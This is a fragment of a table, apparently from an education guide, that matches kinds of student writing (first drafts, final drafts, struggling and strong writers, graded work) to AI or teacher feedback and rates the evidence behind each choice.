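| First draft that no teacher would comment on in time | AI feedback on one point, with lesson time to revise | It beats no comments, and a teacher can catch errors in a later version | Fairly good for revised drafts, thin for later writing |
| Final draft | The teacher reads it and writes one short point for the next piece | There is nothing left to revise, and students want a reader | Weak, mostly interviews and argument |
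| Struggling writer | Teacher feedback, spoken during the lesson if possible. If AI drafts the comment, the teacher first decides what it should be about | GPT-3.5 was far behind teachers in choosing these students' next step | Good for GPT-3.5, scarce for current models |
| Strong writer | Teacher-reviewed AI feedback, without routine requests for more detail | GPT-3.5 was least accurate on strong essays, and adding material seems to help these students less | Good for GPT-3.5's accuracy, weaker for the rest |
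| Graded work | The teacher reads all of it and decides the mark, and follows the exam rules on help with drafts | A wrong judgment can cost the student marks, and exam rules require a person to decide | A matter of rules more than research |
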